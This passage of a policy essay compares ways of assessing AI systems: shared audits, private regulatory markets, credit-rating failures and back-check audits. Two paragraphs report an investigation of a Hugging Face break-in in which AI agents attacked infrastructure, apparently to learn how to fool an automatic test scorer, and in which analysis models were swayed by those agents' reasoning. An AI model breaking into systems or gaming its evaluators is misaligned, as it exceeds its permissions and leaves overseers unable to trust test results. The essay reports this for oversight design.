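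**Mutual recognition.** If California, Illinois and the EU each required a separate $1 million audit of Larch, accepting one another's audits could save it $2 million a year. But Larch could then choose whichever place had the most lenient auditors. It would be safer for each authority to accept the others' evidence but reach its own conclusion. For example, all three could use the same 500 test results, while the EU applied the duties in its AI Act and Illinois checked whether Larch had followed its framework. This would save less money, but one authority's poor judgement wouldn't bind the others.

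### A market for regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a more ambitious arrangement in which a government licenses private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

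A private regulator could carry findings across some of the gaps in the table. If the EU and California licensed the same one, it could send both the same evidence, and an insurer could ask to see that evidence too. The government would need to know only whether AI agents caused less harm, not the best way to test them.

This works if harm is frequent enough to measure. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each oversee 1,000 businesses that use AI agents. If each business's yearly chance of a serious loss is 2 per cent under the strict regulator and 4 per cent under the lenient one, the government can expect about 20 losses a year in the first group and 40 in the second, and it will probably notice the difference within a year.

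Suppose each regulator oversees five frontier developers, and each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent under the strict regulator and 0.2 per cent under the lenient one. On average, the strict regulator's group would have a catastrophe every 200 years and the lenient one's every 100. Until the first catastrophe, both regulators would have perfect records, and developers would have reason to choose the lenient one because it cost them less. The government would have to inspect how each regulator works, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to make unnecessary. Regulatory markets are therefore promising for ordinary business agents but a poor idea for catastrophic risk unless the government also sets minimum safeguards.

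### Credit ratings and the danger of one assessor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks, investors and regulators all relied on the same few credit-rating agencies. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many investment funds could buy only such securities. When the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, the same mistake affected both what regulators allowed and what investors bought. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on these ratings in their rules.

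Reliance on credit ratings also did damage when the rating agencies corrected their mistakes, because a downgrade could force many investors to sell at once and push prices down further. Similarly, if every insurance policy and purchase contract required the same AI certificate, withdrawing it could leave thousands of hospitals and banks without insurance or software on the same day. An assessor who knew this might hesitate to withdraw a certificate even for a good reason. Contracts could give customers a short period to switch systems, except when the danger is immediate.

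The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how easily a capable assessor can be wrong at first. METR and Redwood's researchers initially took "PHASEONE" to mean a stage of the agents' project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. Hjalmar Wijk of METR described the AI models that helped with the analysis as "very credulous", because they were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying. An insurer that automatically cancelled a policy after the first two days would have acted on a poor understanding of what happened.

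Two investigations also reached different conclusions about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted the answers to their test. METR and Redwood, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents already had a way to generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Anyone who relied only on the first explanation might have tried to hide the answers more carefully, which would not stop an agent that could already generate them.

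Regulators, insurers and buyers could accept the same logs and test results but decide separately what to do, so that they don't all rely on one assessor's conclusion. They could also pay for back-checks, in which a second assessor repeats some of the audits, as was done with Gujarat's pollution auditors. If a basic audit costs $300,000 and the second assessor repeats one in ten, the extra cost averages $30,000 per audit. The second assessor should use different tests where it can, so that it doesn't miss the same problems as the first.
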